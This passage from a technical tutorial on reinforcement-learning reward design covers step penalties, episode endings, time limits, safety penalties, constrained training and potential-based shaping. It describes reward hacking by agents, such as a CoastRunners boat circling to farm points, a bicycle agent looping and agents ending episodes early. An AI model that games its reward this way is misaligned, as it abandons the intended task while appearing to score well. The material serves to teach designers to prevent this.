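Raising the penalty from 0.03 to 0.08 doesn't change the agent's behavior. Raising it from 0.72 to 0.74 makes the agent end at −1 five times as often, because it switches from the top route to the bottom one. Both routes take five moves if nothing goes wrong, but a fall on the bottom route ends the episode early, and at a penalty of 0.74 the steps saved are worth more than the exit reward lost. Between 1.5 and 1.6, the agent in G starts aiming for the bad exit.

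Some changes don't show up in this table. In *MDP*, Hahsler solved the grid in code at R = −0.04 and found that going left from G has a value of 0.651, while going up has a value of 0.633. The action gap, which is the difference between the best action and the second best, is 0.019. Raising the penalty from 0.04 to 0.05 reverses the choice. But an agent that begins at Start never reaches G at either penalty, because it turns back whenever it slips into F. The designer would discover the change only if something else put the agent in G.

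The average return is a poor guide to when the agent changes its route. Between R = −0.72 and R = −0.74, the route changes, but the return falls only from −3.63 to −3.75. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a mathematical study aimed at language models, explains why this happens in general. With γ below 1, if no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). There is no such limit on changes in the optimal policy. Where two actions tie, a tiny change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one to the other.

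Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for choosing actions more randomly, makes the policy change gradually. With this bonus, the agent in G would choose both directions with similar probability when their values are close. But it would sometimes choose the worse action even when it has learned which is better.

### When ending the episode is worth something

Step rewards stop when an episode ends, so the rules for ending an episode are part of the reward design.

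With a negative step reward, any quick way of ending the episode is a possible shortcut, as calling staff was for the parcel robot. If an episode ends when a walking robot falls over, and the fall carries no penalty, a clumsy robot far from its goal may get its highest total reward by falling at once. The designer can prevent this by adding a large enough penalty for falling or by making the step penalty smaller.

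With a positive step reward, finishing means giving up future rewards. Let b be the reward per step and G the reward for finishing. Putting off the finish by one step earns b, but it delays G, which costs (1 − γ)G. The agent should therefore keep putting it off if

b > (1 − γ)G

At γ = 0.99 and G = 10, a bonus of more than 0.1 per step keeps the agent from ever finishing. Without discounting, any positive bonus has this effect, so the agent in the grid stays forever if R exceeds 0.

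Designers sometimes want this effect. A robot that has to stay upright can learn from a survival bonus, a fixed positive reward for every step before it falls. But the bonus can make an agent look more skilled than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this in 2018 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using the imitation-learning reward that can never go below zero. They replaced the scoring network with an untrained one that gave every action the same score, so the reward contained no information about how the expert moved. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's performance and beat an agent that had learned by copying the expert's actions directly. It can only have learned from being rewarded for staying up.

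The same reward formula failed on tasks that called for speed. In one, a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few steps as possible. In another, it had to push one block next to a second. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent completely failed to learn what the demonstrators were doing. With a learned reward for the state after the episode ends, the agent learned quickly from the same kind of demonstrations.

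This fix changes how much an ending is worth. If the state after the end gives a reward of z on every further step, ending the episode adds γz/(1 − γ) to the return. The scoring network sets z according to whether the expert also ended up in that state, so an ending can earn a high reward if the expert reached it and a low reward if the expert avoided it. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried calculating the sum with the formula and adding it directly, but training was much less stable.

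A third reward formula in the same paper can be positive or negative, but it can still cause this problem. Early in training, the scoring network can easily tell the agent's clumsy actions from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. The agent then often learns to end the episode early before it has learned to imitate anything. A designer who checks only the rewards at the end of training would not notice this.

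### Time limits that count as endings

Training programs usually stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the agent has neither finished nor failed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two cases. The limit may be part of the task, as in a game that lasts three minutes. Or the task may have no deadline, and the limit is used only in training, to restart the agent from a new point so that it gains more varied experience.

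The difference matters because many algorithms learn by *bootstrapping*. After each step, they update the value of the old state using the reward just received plus γ times the current estimate for the new state. At a true ending nothing follows, so they use the reward alone. If they do the same at a time limit, they treat all later rewards and penalties as 0. They then underestimate the penalty for stalling if the step reward is negative, or the value of surviving if it is positive.

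Suppose the parcel robot's corridor is blocked, so it can only wait or call staff. The penalty is 5 for calling staff and 0.09 for every step, and γ is 0.99. Waiting forever has a return of −0.09/(1 − 0.99) = −9, while calling staff has a return of −5 − 0.09 = −5.09, so the robot should call. During training, however, every episode stops after 100 steps.

A robot that waits throughout will find that one step in every 100 ends the episode. If the algorithm treats this as a true ending and the robot's state includes no clock, the value of waiting, v, satisfies

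v = −0.09 + 0.99 × 0.99 × v

This gives v ≈ −4.52, so the robot learns to wait. The reward function was right for the real task, but the time limit halved the apparent total penalty for waiting.

If the time limit exists only for training, the algorithm should keep bootstrapping when time runs out. The second 0.99 then drops out of the equation, and the value of waiting is −9 again. If the limit is real, the robot should call staff when 83 or more steps remain and wait when fewer remain, because waiting then has the higher return. Its policy can make that switch only if the remaining time is part of its input.

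*Making Complex Decisions* also uses the grid to show that the right action in G depends on the number of steps left as well as the step penalty. An agent with only three steps left has to go up past the −1 exit to have any chance of reaching +1, but one with 100 steps left has time to take the safe route.

Pardo and colleagues compared the treatments in a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move cost 1, standing still cost nothing, and episodes stopped after three steps. The three agents learned different policies:

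- An agent with no clock that treated the limit as a true ending always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time.
- An agent that knew the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stood still.
- An agent that kept bootstrapping at the limit learned to go for the goal worth 50 from anywhere.

The first agent's mistake comes from averaging two kinds of update. Its estimate for a square next to the larger goal is 49. For squares further away, a third of the updates treat the move as the last one, and the rest add the discounted estimate of the next square. This gives about 31 at two moves from the goal, 20 at three and 12 at four. The estimate of 12 is wrong with or without the three-step limit. With the limit, the true value at four moves is 0, because the agent cannot reach the goal and should stand still. Without the limit, it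 is about 45.

The second and third agents are each right for a different task. If the task really ends after three steps, standing still avoids pointless moves. If the task has no deadline, a goal worth 50 is better than a goal worth 20, even when the larger goal is much further away. At γ = 0.99, walking ten moves to the larger goal has a return of about 36, compared with 19 for stepping onto an adjacent smaller one.

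In the Hopper task, with a real limit of 300 steps, an agent that knew the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This works well in a timed run, but a robot that has to keep going would end up on the floor. An agent that didn't know the remaining time and used no discounting sometimes learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying alive. Pardo and colleagues also trained an agent for the task without a deadline, and kept bootstrapping at the limit. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, it could hop for at least a million steps.

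Bootstrapping at the limit helps only if the value estimates are reasonably accurate. An agent that never gets beyond the first part of a long task can only guess the value of what comes next. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting states widely, so that even short episodes cover the later parts of the task.

### Choosing a penalty from both sides

A step penalty can be too small or too large, so the designer has to compare the intended policy with both slower and quicker alternatives. Each quicker alternative sets an upper limit on the penalty, as the parcel robot's shortcuts did, and each slower one sets a lower limit, which she calculates in the same way. The penalty has to lie between the largest lower limit and the smallest upper limit.

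Suppose she wants the agent in the grid to head for +1 without pushing against walls, and to go the long way round from F and G. To stop it pushing against walls, the penalty must be above 0.022 in H and 0.027 in E. To keep it from taking the shortcuts, the penalty must be below 0.045 in G and 0.085 in F. A single penalty for every step must therefore be between 0.027 and 0.045. The textbook's 0.04 works but is near the top of that range. A penalty of 0.035 could be off by more than a fifth in either direction without changing the policy.

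The list of alternatives has to include every way of ending the episode, such as falling over or calling staff, and every way of delaying its end. If the agent also receives a survival bonus, the designer has to combine it with the penalty, because only the net reward per step matters. The designer should also treat time limits as the training program does, since their treatment can change the usable range of penalties.

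This range applies to the optimal policy. A designer may have other reasons to raise or lower the penalty, because a penalty can also encourage an agent to explore during training, and a length penalty can make a language model do nothing. If the largest lower limit is above the smallest upper limit, no step penalty will produce the intended policy, and the designer has to change the other rewards or the rules for ending the episode.

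## How large a penalty must be to rule out a forbidden shortcut

Suppose the parcel robot has scanned its parcel and can reach the office in twelve steps along the corridor or in four steps through a laboratory that it must not enter. The reward is 10 for delivery and −0.5 for each step. The corridor route returns 10 − 6 = 4 and the laboratory route returns 10 − 2 = 8, so a one-off penalty for entering the laboratory has to be more than 4 to make the corridor the better route.

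The penalty must be larger than what the agent gains from the shortcut. Here the shortcut saves eight steps at 0.5 each, so the penalty must be more than 4. If building work lengthens the corridor route to 20 steps, the shortcut saves 16 steps and the penalty must be more than 8.

The designer could also end the episode when the robot enters the laboratory, so that it loses the delivery reward as well. If the robot enters on its second step, its return is −1 minus the penalty, and the twelve-step corridor route is better even without a penalty. But if the corridor route takes 30 steps, its return is −5, and the robot does best to enter the laboratory unless the penalty is more than 4.

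A designer can make these calculations if she knows every route. If she knows only how large the rewards can get, she needs a penalty that works in the worst case.

### When the violation comes after the mistake

When a car is going too fast to avoid a pedestrian, the collision has not happened yet but is already inevitable. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call such a state irrecoverable in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. The agent receives the penalty only at the collision, so discounting shrinks it, and the agent may collect rewards in the meantime.

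They assume that actions have certain outcomes and that every reward lies between r_min and r_max. An unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps, counting the action itself. After the violation the agent stays in the unsafe state and pays C on every step for ever. At best, the unsafe action earns r_max for H steps before the payments start, for a return of

(r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ)/(1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe for ever. At worst it then earns r_min on every step, which comes to r_min/(1 − γ). The penalty is large enough if even this worst safe return is higher than the best unsafe one, which rearranges to

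C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between −1 and 1, the bound gives these values:

| Discount factor γ | Steps to violation H | C per step | Total from the violation onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.02 | 102 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 1.21 | 121 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.46 | 446 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.22 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.74 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 75,296 | about 753,000 |

The last column is C/(1 − γ), the single penalty that would have the same effect. The agent with γ = 0.9 needs a smaller penalty when the violation follows immediately, because it gives less weight to the future rewards that might make the violation worthwhile. But it needs an enormous penalty when the violation comes 100 steps later.

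The paper's assumption counts H from the first irrecoverable state, which the agent enters one step after choosing the unsafe action, so the count is one too low. A designer who measures H this way should add 1 to it, though this makes little difference when γ is 0.99.

The bound can be far larger than a particular task requires. For the parcel robot, with rewards between −0.5 and 10, γ = 0.99 and H = 1, it gives 0.61 per step, or 61 in total. A penalty of about 4.5 would keep the robot out of the laboratory at that discount factor. The bound is higher because it allows for an agent that earns 10 on every step until the violation and would lose 0.5 on every step forever if it stayed safe.

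Thomas and colleagues built the formula into a training program that learns to predict the results of actions. The program updates C using the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, and it trains on predicted sequences of 10 steps with γ = 0.99. They tested it on simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one task, without touching the ground with their heads. They removed the usual survival bonus from the tasks because it already rewards the robot for not falling. The program earned rewards comparable to those of several other safe-learning methods, with fewer violations.

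For the bound to hold, the reward function must also penalise every violation. No penalty size would have helped the navigation robot whose designer forgot about lava, and none would help a language-model agent whose forbidden actions go undetected.

### How the task rewards affect the penalty

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study a one-off penalty for failure, also in a deterministic environment. They prove that if there is an upper limit on how long an agent can delay an unavoidable failure, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe wherever safety is possible, and so does any larger penalty. Because the agent then never incurs it, the penalty does not affect which safe policy is best.

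The minimum penalty needed to rule out a shortcut can grow exponentially with the time to failure. In one example, a robot on a shelf earns −1 per time unit until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the edge, it earns +1 per time unit while it falls, and then breaks. The robot starts at the edge, five time units from the far end, and each time unit of delay reduces a reward's weight to 37% of its previous value. The minimum penalty for breaking is 4.4 if the fall lasts one time unit and 39 if it lasts three.

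Making the agent more far-sighted lowers the minimum penalty only up to a point. For the one-unit fall, the minimum is 59 if a reward keeps 0.7% of its weight after one time unit, 4.4 if it keeps 37% and 5.4 if it keeps 90%. The rise from 4.4 to 5.4 comes from the negative reward for crossing the shelf, which also counts for more when the agent looks further ahead.

The penalty can be much smaller if it is applied earlier. If the robot receives it on leaving the shelf instead of on hitting the ground, a penalty of 1.63 is enough to rule out the one-unit fall, even if the robot still collects the rewards for falling. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest sign that failure has become unavoidable, although designers often don't know exactly where that point is.

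They also varied the task reward for a simulated satellite that has to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range, with γ = 0.6:

| Reward for the task | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 for resting at the target position, 0 otherwise | Any above 0 |
| 1 for being near the target position at any speed | 111 |
| A cost for high speed and for using the thruster | 136 |

With the second reward, a satellite moving too fast to be saved still earns something as it passes the target. With the third, a satellite that could be saved loses reward by slowing down, and failing ends those losses. A designer therefore needs a smaller penalty if she removes rewards that an agent bound to fail could still collect, and deductions that a safe agent would incur.

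These results are about exact optimal policies. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network approximates the values.

### When the agent can slip

If moves can go wrong, even the best policy may sometimes end in a forbidden state. The designer can then aim for the policy with the lowest chance of a violation. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the *Minmax penalty* as the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy meet this goal, whatever the task rewards are within a given range. The paper studies forbidden states that end the episode.

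Their theory uses two properties of the environment. The *diameter* D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The *controllability* C, which is unrelated to the cost C above, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. It is the smallest non-zero difference between two policies in the probability of ending safely from the same state. The formula for the reward at a forbidden state is

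min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) · D/C}

R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest task rewards. Over at most D expected steps, two policies can differ in task reward by at most (R_MAX − R_MIN) · D. If one policy is less safe, it incurs the penalty at least C more often. With a penalty above (R_MAX − R_MIN) · D/C, the less safe policy therefore loses more than it could gain.

For example, a robot moves along a chain of four states, in this order: a staircase, a landing, a corridor and an office. The episode ends when the robot falls down the staircase or reaches the office. On the landing and in the corridor, it can drive fast or slowly. Driving fast moves it one state towards the office 80% of the time and one state towards the staircase the other 20%. Driving slowly moves it one state towards the office 25% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it is. Every step gives a reward of −1.

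| On the landing | In the corridor | Expected steps from the landing | Chance of a fall from the landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 8 | 0% |
| Slow | Fast | 6.25 | 0% |
| Fast | Slow | 4.2 | 20% |
| Fast | Fast | 2.14 | 23.8% |

The longest expected time is 8 steps, so D = 8. The smallest non-zero difference in safety is 3.8 percentage points, between the last two policies, so C = 0.038. If task rewards can range from −1 to 0, the formula gives −1 × 8/0.038 = −210.

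In this task, a much smaller penalty is enough. The safe policy, driving slowly only on the landing, returns −6.25. Driving fast throughout returns −2.14 minus 0.238 times the penalty for a fall, where the penalty excludes the step's own −1. The safe policy is therefore better when the penalty is more than 17.25.

In the original theorem, the formula was an exact threshold. Whatever the task rewards, any penalty larger than the threshold would make the optimal policy safe, and any smaller one would make it unsafe. The chain is a counterexample to the second part, because a penalty of 20 is below the threshold and already gives a safe policy. In the 2024 version, Nangue Tasse and colleagues replace the exact threshold with a lower and an upper bound on the Minmax penalty. They state that D and C can be learned by evaluating policies, but that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so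 no known method does it efficiently in every case.

The range of rewards in the formula also has to include 0. Every step in the chain gives −1, so a designer might enter −1 for both R_MIN and R_MAX. The formula would then give a penalty of −1, which is no worse than an ordinary step, and the robot would drive fast and fall in 23.8% of episodes.

### Estimating the penalty during training

If a penalty of 210 is certain to work but 17.25 is enough, both give the same optimal policy, though learning can take longer with 210. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid with lava. With small penalties the agents still entered the lava, and with large ones they needed more steps to learn. Massiani and colleagues also warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration.

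The right penalty size also depends on how often moves go wrong. In the lava grid without slips, a fairly small penalty was enough to keep the agent safe. As slips became more frequent, the training program produced larger penalties, and the agent took longer routes farther from the lava. It still failed more often, because it started next to the lava and could slip in before getting away.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for finding the penalty during training. The agent records the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference between them as the penalty for an unsafe transition. This difference is used in place of (R_MAX − R_MIN) · D, the most that one policy could gain over another. The rule has no settings to tune and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

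The rule doesn't divide by C, so it sets the penalty too low in the chain. Suppose the value estimates are accurate and the highest is 0. While the robot drives fast, the value of the landing is −2.14 minus 0.238 times the penalty. The rule sets the penalty equal to the size of that value, so the penalty settles at about 2.8, far below 17.25, and the robot would go on driving fast.

Estimates made during training can be further apart than the true values, which would make the penalty larger. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that agents using the rule learned safe policies in complex simulated control tasks. But the chain shows that the rule can't guarantee safety, so a designer should still measure how often the trained agent commits violations.

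### Why a penalty cannot select a chosen risk

Not every designer wants the lowest possible risk. Suppose the parcel robot can take four routes past a staircase, and the designer would accept a 10% chance of a fall. (The figures are high to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| Route | Chance of a fall | Return before penalty | Penalty 10 | Penalty 20 | Penalty 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |
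| Along the far wall | 5% | 6 | 5.5 | **5** | 3.5 |
| Down the middle | 10% | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Along the edge | 20% | 8 | **6** | 4 | −2 |

The route along the edge is best for penalties up to 13.3, the route along the far wall for penalties from 13.3 to 40, and the long way round for penalties above 40. No penalty makes the middle route best. Similarly, a small increase in the textbook grid's step penalty made the share of episodes ending at the bad exit jump from 3.6% to 19%, with no values in between.

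The designer can reach 10% risk by having the robot take the far wall two times in three and the edge the rest of the time. This mixture returns 6.67 on average, more than the middle route. But it is optimal only at a penalty of exactly 13.3, where the far wall and the edge give equal returns. At that penalty the robot does equally well by taking the edge every time, so the reward does not keep its risk at 10%.

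Massiani and colleagues show the same problem in a smaller example. A controller takes a risky action with probability θ, and its expected return with a penalty p is 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p). The designer wants θ to be at most 0.1. The best θ is 1 when the penalty is below 10 and 0 when it is above 10. At exactly 10, every θ has the same return, including θ = 1, which always fails.

Requiring zero risk avoids this difficulty because no two policies need to have equal returns. A large enough penalty gives every unsafe policy a lower return than the best safe one.

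### Limits with an adjustable multiplier

A designer can instead state the limit directly. In a *constrained* problem, the agent maximises its expected return while keeping a separate expected cost, such as the number of falls per episode, at or below a limit d. A common way to solve this is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and to adjust the multiplier λ during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

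Here η sets the size of each adjustment. λ rises when the robot falls more often than the limit allows and drops when it falls less often.

Take the four routes with d = 0.1, η = 10 and λ starting at 0. The robot takes the edge and falls 20% of the time, so λ rises by 1 per round. After λ passes 13.3, the robot switches to the far wall. Its risk is now 5%, so λ drops by 0.5 per round until the robot switches back. Over many rounds it spends a third of the time on the edge, and its average risk is 10%, as the designer asked. But the robot she has when training stops takes either the edge or the far wall, with a risk of 20% or 5%. To get 10%, she has to keep both policies and alternate between them. (Real agents change their policies more gradually than this one.)

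The main advantage of a limit is that the designer doesn't have to work out how many points a fall is worth. If she later multiplies the task rewards by ten, a fixed penalty of 20 becomes far too small, because the switching points move to 133 and 400. With a limit, the multiplier would adjust to the new rewards, and the 10% limit would not need to change.

With a limit of zero, the two methods are nearly the same. The measured cost can't be below the limit, so λ rises after every round with a violation and never drops. λ then acts as a penalty that grows until the violations stop, so a designer who wants zero risk gains little beyond not having to choose the penalty's size.

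The usual limit is weak because it applies to an average. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an agent can stay within a limit on expected cost and still have a rare catastrophic failure. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) address a related problem by limiting the largest cost at any point along a trajectory, so that many low-cost steps can't make up for one very bad one.

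Another approach is to track the cost so far in the state, as a reward machine tracks stages, and to penalise the agent only once it exceeds its budget. Being over budget is then a forbidden state, which a large enough penalty can rule out as before. This works for a budget within each episode, such as two minutes in a restricted area, but not for a limit on probability, such as a 10% chance of a fall.

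### How the methods compare in tests

Tests have not settled whether penalties or constrained algorithms work better. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods satisfied the constraints and did better than a well-known constrained algorithm. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the cost limit of two constrained algorithms to 0 in a simulated navigation task with hazards. Agents trained with either algorithm still collided often, while an agent with a learned penalty collided far less but earned less reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also note that researchers usually test constrained methods with generous limits, such as 25, so a limit of 0 is an unusually hard test.

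More recent work aims to fix particular weaknesses of constrained training. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Spaan and Kooij, 2026) attributes violations by agents that learn from stored experience to ignoring costs during exploration and underestimating future costs. *SafeMPO* (Mattick and colleagues, 2026) reports more stable training early on, when the agent doesn't yet know where the limits are, and results equal to or better than those of carefully tuned constrained methods.

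Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) address the delay in the multiplier, which can make an agent swing back and forth across the limit. Their method also accounts for how far the agent is from the safety boundary. They report that, in navigation and movement tasks, it earns higher returns within the limits than the best existing multiplier and penalty methods. This is direct evidence for constraints, but researchers on both sides have mostly tested their own methods and found them better.

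An agent that has no model of its surroundings learns about a penalty, or a cost with a multiplier, by incurring it. If even one violation during training is unacceptable, the designer needs something that blocks the action. Oh and colleagues study a *safety filter*, a program that checks each action and replaces it if it would take the agent to a state from which it might not be able to stay safe. They prove that if the filter blocks only such actions, an agent trained and used with it can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails. In their simulated tests, the filtered agents committed no violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones.

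The proof assumes a perfect filter, and building one requires knowing every state from which the agent can always stay safe. This is easy in the laboratory example, because the filter only has to stop the robot at the door. It is harder for a fast car among pedestrians, because the designer first has to work out the car's stopping distance at every speed.

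## Rewards for intermediate steps

Penalties keep an agent away from a forbidden route, but they don't help it find the intended one. The parcel robot earns 10 only if it scans the parcel and then covers the five metres to the office. A robot that moves at random early in training will rarely do both, and until it does, it can't learn that scanning leads to a reward. Designers therefore often add a subgoal reward, such as a bonus for the scan. Extra rewards that guide an agent are called *shaping*. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviews 19 papers on self-driving cars and identifies 13 of them, with high confidence, as using shaping, for example by penalising a car for straying from the centre of its lane.

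A bonus adds to the return of every trajectory that includes the scan, and a trajectory may include the scan many times.

### How a small bonus can outweigh the goal

Suppose the designer pays a bonus b for each scan. The scanner needs one step to reset, so a robot that stays at the station can scan the same parcel every second step. Counted from the first scan, its return is

b + γ²b + γ⁴b + … = b/(1 − γ²)

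At γ = 0.99, a robot that scans forever and never delivers collects a discounted total of about 50b. With a bonus of b = 1, that total is about 50, which exceeds the delivery reward of 10. For delivery to be the better choice, b has to stay below about 10 × (1 − 0.99²), or 0.2.

The exact limit also depends on the distance to the office. A robot that delivers gets the bonus once and, five steps later, the reward of 10, so its return is b + γ⁵ × 10. Delivering has a higher return than scanning forever if b < 10γ³(1 − γ²).

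| Discount factor γ | Return from scanning forever with b = 1 | Limit on b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 0.020 |

If the office were 100 steps from the station, the limit at γ = 0.99 would be 0.07. Raising γ increased the value of the intended path relative to the unscanned delivery, but here it makes the loop more attractive to the agent.

Without discounting, any positive bonus makes the loop's total reward grow without limit. A penalty of c per step can prevent this, because each round of the loop takes two steps and so subtracts 2c from the total. With a penalty of 0.4, each round lowers the total if the bonus is below 0.8.

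### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. Klassen's lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* quote their report that the bicycle kept circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Each circle earned the agent a net reward.

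The slides reduce the problem to a row of positions with the goal at one end. Every ordinary move gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives -1. Moving forward and then back therefore gives a net reward of 1, so a bicycle that repeats this can accumulate an arbitrarily large reward without ever reaching the goal.

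Better algorithms may remove the need for such a bonus. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) cites work, done about 20 years after the original experiments, in which a single agent learned to steer a bicycle model to its target without shaping.

A loop can also come from a reward that nobody designed for training. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. According to OpenAI,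 that score was higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

The post proposes learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate episodes, and transferring a general idea of racing from similar games. It warns that with transfer, an agent might learn from many games that driving off the road carries a small penalty, then wrongly apply that lesson where the stakes are higher.

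### Paying for each step only once

The designer can stop the agent from looping to collect the same bonus by giving each bonus only once per episode. The state then has to record which bonuses the agent has collected, as a reward machine does.

An agent can gain from a detour even if it receives each intermediate reward only once. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) trained agents to find their way through a network of street locations. In one version, the reward started 200 metres from the goal and rose steadily from 0 to the full goal reward at 100 metres, where the agent counted as having arrived. To stop agents from circling the goal, the researchers rewarded each location only once, and only if the agent was getting closer. They note that an agent could still earn slightly more by taking a longer path.

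For example, on a street with locations at 180, 160, 140 and 120 metres from the goal, the agent receives 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2 times the goal reward before it arrives. On a longer street with one more location, at 130 metres, it receives another 0.7. The researchers reported only the rewards at the destination, so these extra rewards did not inflate their results.

For the parcel robot, a one-off bonus of 2 for scanning raises the limit on the step penalty from 0.8 to (10 + 2 − 6)/5 = 1.2. The bonus helps here because the designer always wants the scan. If some parcels arrived already scanned, the robot could make a pointless trip to the station to get the bonus.

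### Extra rewards that cancel out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which they set out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Take a trajectory that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and ends in s_T. The extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

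[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The return of every trajectory from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and so does every policy's expected return from that state. The ranking of policies stays the same, so an optimal policy stays optimal. If the episode never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

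For the parcel robot, let the potential be 2 when the parcel is scanned and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The intended path then collects these extra rewards:

| Steps | What the robot does | Extra reward per step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Drives to the station | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Scans the parcel | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.46 |
| 4–7 | Drives towards the office | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | −0.50 |
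| 8 | Delivers the parcel | 0 − 2 = −2 | −0.96 |

The robot gets a bonus when it scans the parcel and loses the same amount by the end of the episode. Scanning again earns no bonus because the parcel is already scanned, and that step has a reward of −0.2 like any other. In the simplified bicycle example, potentials that rise by 3 per position add 3 for a move forward and subtract 3 for a move back. The total reward for a round trip is then −2, the same as without shaping.

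According to the slides, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). The action gap therefore stays the same too, and potential-based shaping can't repair reward sizes that favour the shortcut. With a step penalty of 1 and no discounting, the parcel robot does best to skip the scan, whatever potential the designer chooses.

The 1999 paper also proves that any extra reward on transitions without this form changes the optimal policy in some task. An ordinary scanning bonus of 0.1 lacks this form but is harmless in the robot's task at γ = 0.99. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. A designer who knows the task well can therefore choose from more extra rewards than one who needs a guarantee for every task.

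### The potential at the end of an episode

The most common way to lose the guarantee is to leave a potential in place when the episode ends. Suppose the designer gives the office a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0, with γ = 0.95 and no step penalty:

| Path | Original return | Leftover potential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan, then deliver | 0.95⁷ × 10 = 6.98 | 0.95⁸ × 10 = 6.63 | 13.62 |
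| Deliver unscanned | 0.95² × 6 = 5.42 | 0.95³ × 10 = 8.57 | 13.99 |

Both paths end at the office with the same potential, but the shortcut gets there sooner, so its final potential is discounted less. The shortcut now has the higher total. If the final potential is 0, the totals are 6.98 and 5.42 again.

Setting the final potential to 0 can produce rewards that look wrong. Suppose a walking robot's potential is minus its distance from the goal in metres. If it falls 20 metres from the goal and the episode ends, it receives +20 on the last step. The designer can leave this reward in place because a robot that walks the 20 metres collects the same total along the way (without discounting). A designer who wants to discourage falling needs to add a penalty for it to the original reward.

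Without discounting, the theorem needs a further assumption, because later potentials count in full. The slides assume that every policy eventually reaches the end of the episode from every state, and that no rewards follow. Then the final potential can be any number, as long as it is the same for every ending. The goal's potential of 9 in the bicycle example therefore doesn't change which policy is best.

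For shaping, a time limit used only in training does not count as the end of an episode. If the algorithm keeps bootstrapping at the limit, the leftover potential cancels out, because shaping has lowered the value estimate for the last state by the same amount. If the limit is a real deadline, the potential must drop to 0 when time runs out.

### Choosing the potential

A good potential is close to the value of each state under the optimal policy. If it equals that value exactly, the optimal value of every state becomes 0 after shaping. The agent then doesn't need to look ahead, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward.

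Designers don't know the optimal values before training, so they estimate them. The 1999 paper used a grid in which a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, and each step gives a reward of -1. An agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so the estimated value of a square was minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

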